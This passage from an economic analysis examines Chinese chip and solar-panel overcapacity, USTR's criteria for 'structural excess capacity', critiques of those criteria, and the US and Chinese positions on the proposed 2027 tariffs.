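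The drawback is dependence on China. US suppliers told the Commerce Department that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. If low prices kept other countries from building plants, a war or an export ban could stop server production by cutting off the supply of very cheap parts.

### Why solar panels got cheaper

Subsidized overbuilding made solar panels cheaper around the world. Plants making silicon wafers for solar cells used 57 percent of their capacity in 2022, down from 78 percent in 2019, according to Rhodium Group's *Overcapacity at the Gate*. Chinese companies kept building, and in 2023 the price of panels fell by almost half. Manufacturers lost money, while buyers in many countries installed far more panels than before.

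Subsidies were not the only reason. Polysilicon prices were also falling from an unusual peak, and manufacturers had become more efficient over many years. In 2023 and 2024, solar companies in OECD countries received larger subsidies than their Chinese competitors, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of Finland's central bank. By then, Chinese companies already had an advantage of scale.

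Four conditions allowed the surplus to reach buyers everywhere:

| Condition | Solar panels | Older-generation chips | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard product | Yes | Partly: there are many types, and changing foundries takes time | No: software and chip designs are hard to move |
| Many makers | Yes | Yes, for most types | No: one main foundry and three HBM makers |
| Equipment for sale | Yes | Mostly | No: China can't buy the most advanced machines |
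| Open export | Mostly, despite US tariffs | Mostly, despite US tariffs | No: the US and Chinese governments both restrict trade |

The equipment is the hardest condition to get around. No matter how much money a government offers, a company can't build a leading-edge fab without the machines. Even for older-generation chips, Zhao said in November, tight equipment supplies made some delivery dates uncertain.

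The other conditions could change sooner. Google and Amazon already use their own chips alongside Nvidia's, and a customer who rents an AI model over the internet may not care which chip runs it. If China had spare computing power, it could sell that abroad instead of accelerators. But Chinese companies were severely short of computing power themselves in October 2026. China would probably have to make its own advanced chipmaking machines before it could produce a surplus like the one in solar panels.

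### How USTR measures "structural excess capacity"

The US government has made overcapacity its legal basis for new tariffs on 14 economies, including China, Taiwan and South Korea. According to Econbrowser's *Identifying "Excess Structural Capacity" without Most Relevant Data* (2026), a post by economist Menzie Chinn, the US Trade Representative defines structural excess capacity as capacity or production that government policy helped create or sustain and that persistently exceeds what would exist under market conditions. A slump can also leave plants idle, but that surplus goes away when demand recovers or companies close plants.

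In a 2010 model by the economists Bruce Blonigen and Wesley Wilson, a subsidy lowers the cost of building capacity, so a company builds more than its home customers need and exports the rest even in a normal year. To measure this effect directly, officials would need to know the size of the subsidy and how much the company would have built without it.

USTR relies mostly on symptoms: trade surpluses, low use of capacity, a low share of manufacturing income going to workers, and companies that survive despite losses. Chinn objects that these don't show how much a subsidy lowered costs, and that a trade surplus may only mean a country is good at making something. The trade research group Global Trade Alert counted 33 such symptoms in USTR's March announcement of the investigations but only seven specific government policies. The announcement named no policy that had caused the surplus in ten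 of the 16 economies then under investigation.

The best-known sign of excess capacity is that factories use less than about 80 percent of what they have. USTR wrote in March that the world's factories were running at 75.0 to 75.9 percent of capacity, below the roughly 80 percent it considers healthy. Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is "Structural Excess Capacity"?* (2026) traces that benchmark to studies of steel. Lincicome (2026), a trade specialist at the Cato Institute, argues that spare capacity is normal in any large market economy, since companies keep some for sudden orders and idle some for maintenance. US factories have run below 80 percent for most of the past two decades.

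By this benchmark the chip industry has no surplus. SMIC and Hua Hong are close to or above full capacity, the ten largest foundries use about 88 percent of their 8-inch capacity, and TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs are full. But plants can be full even when subsidies have created a surplus. Suppose a subsidized foundry can make 100,000 wafers a month, but buyers want only 70,000 at a price that covers the full cost. If the foundry cuts its price until it sells all 100,000, it runs at full capacity, even though it would have built a smaller plant without the subsidy. That surplus wouldn't show up in the benchmark, which can also make a slump look like a surplus.

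A finding about all of a country's manufacturing also describes AI hardware poorly. Taiwan may have too much capacity in some industries, but its AI chip plants can't meet demand. USTR's definition of excess capacity would count any lasting capacity that a subsidy adds beyond what the market would build, including plants that exist only because of the CHIPS Act. If Taiwan's government paid for a fab that TSMC considered too risky to build alone, the fab would meet part of that definition even though it would relieve a shortage for AI companies. USTR's draft avoids the worst of this problem by exempting Taiwanese servers and chips.

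### Washington's and Beijing's positions

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer says that trading partners have used subsidies, low wages and other distortions to weaken US manufacturing, and that years of international declarations changed little. His office lists nine kinds of unfair practice by China and names semiconductors among 22 affected industries, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

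China's trade promotion council, like the foreign ministry, rejects the charge of overcapacity in a statement reported in 第一财经's *中国贸促会就美方公布所谓“结构性产能过剩”301调查结果并拟加征关税做出回应* (2026). It says supply should be judged by looking at world demand, technical progress and investment cycles, and that tariffs will raise costs for US companies. The point about cycles fits older-generation chips well, since the 2023 surplus had become a shortage by 2026. But China's plan to make 80 percent of the chips it needs by 2030 is a political target, and companies that follow it may keep building when demand falls again.

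Some US critics of China also dislike USTR's approach. Kilcrease and Gertz of CNAS told USTR that China's excess capacity is on a categorically different scale from other countries'. ITIF urged USTR to concentrate on China in its *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations of Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that tariffs on 14 economies will hurt US efforts to solve the problem.

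The proposed tariffs on the 14 economies could take effect as early as late January 2027, according to China Money Network, and USTR can still change them. The rate for the delayed tariff on Chinese chips is due by late May. Zhao expects capacity to be very tight in 2027. A high tariff on Chinese chips would push their US buyers toward foundries in Taiwan and elsewhere, where they would compete with AI companies for the same power-chip lines.
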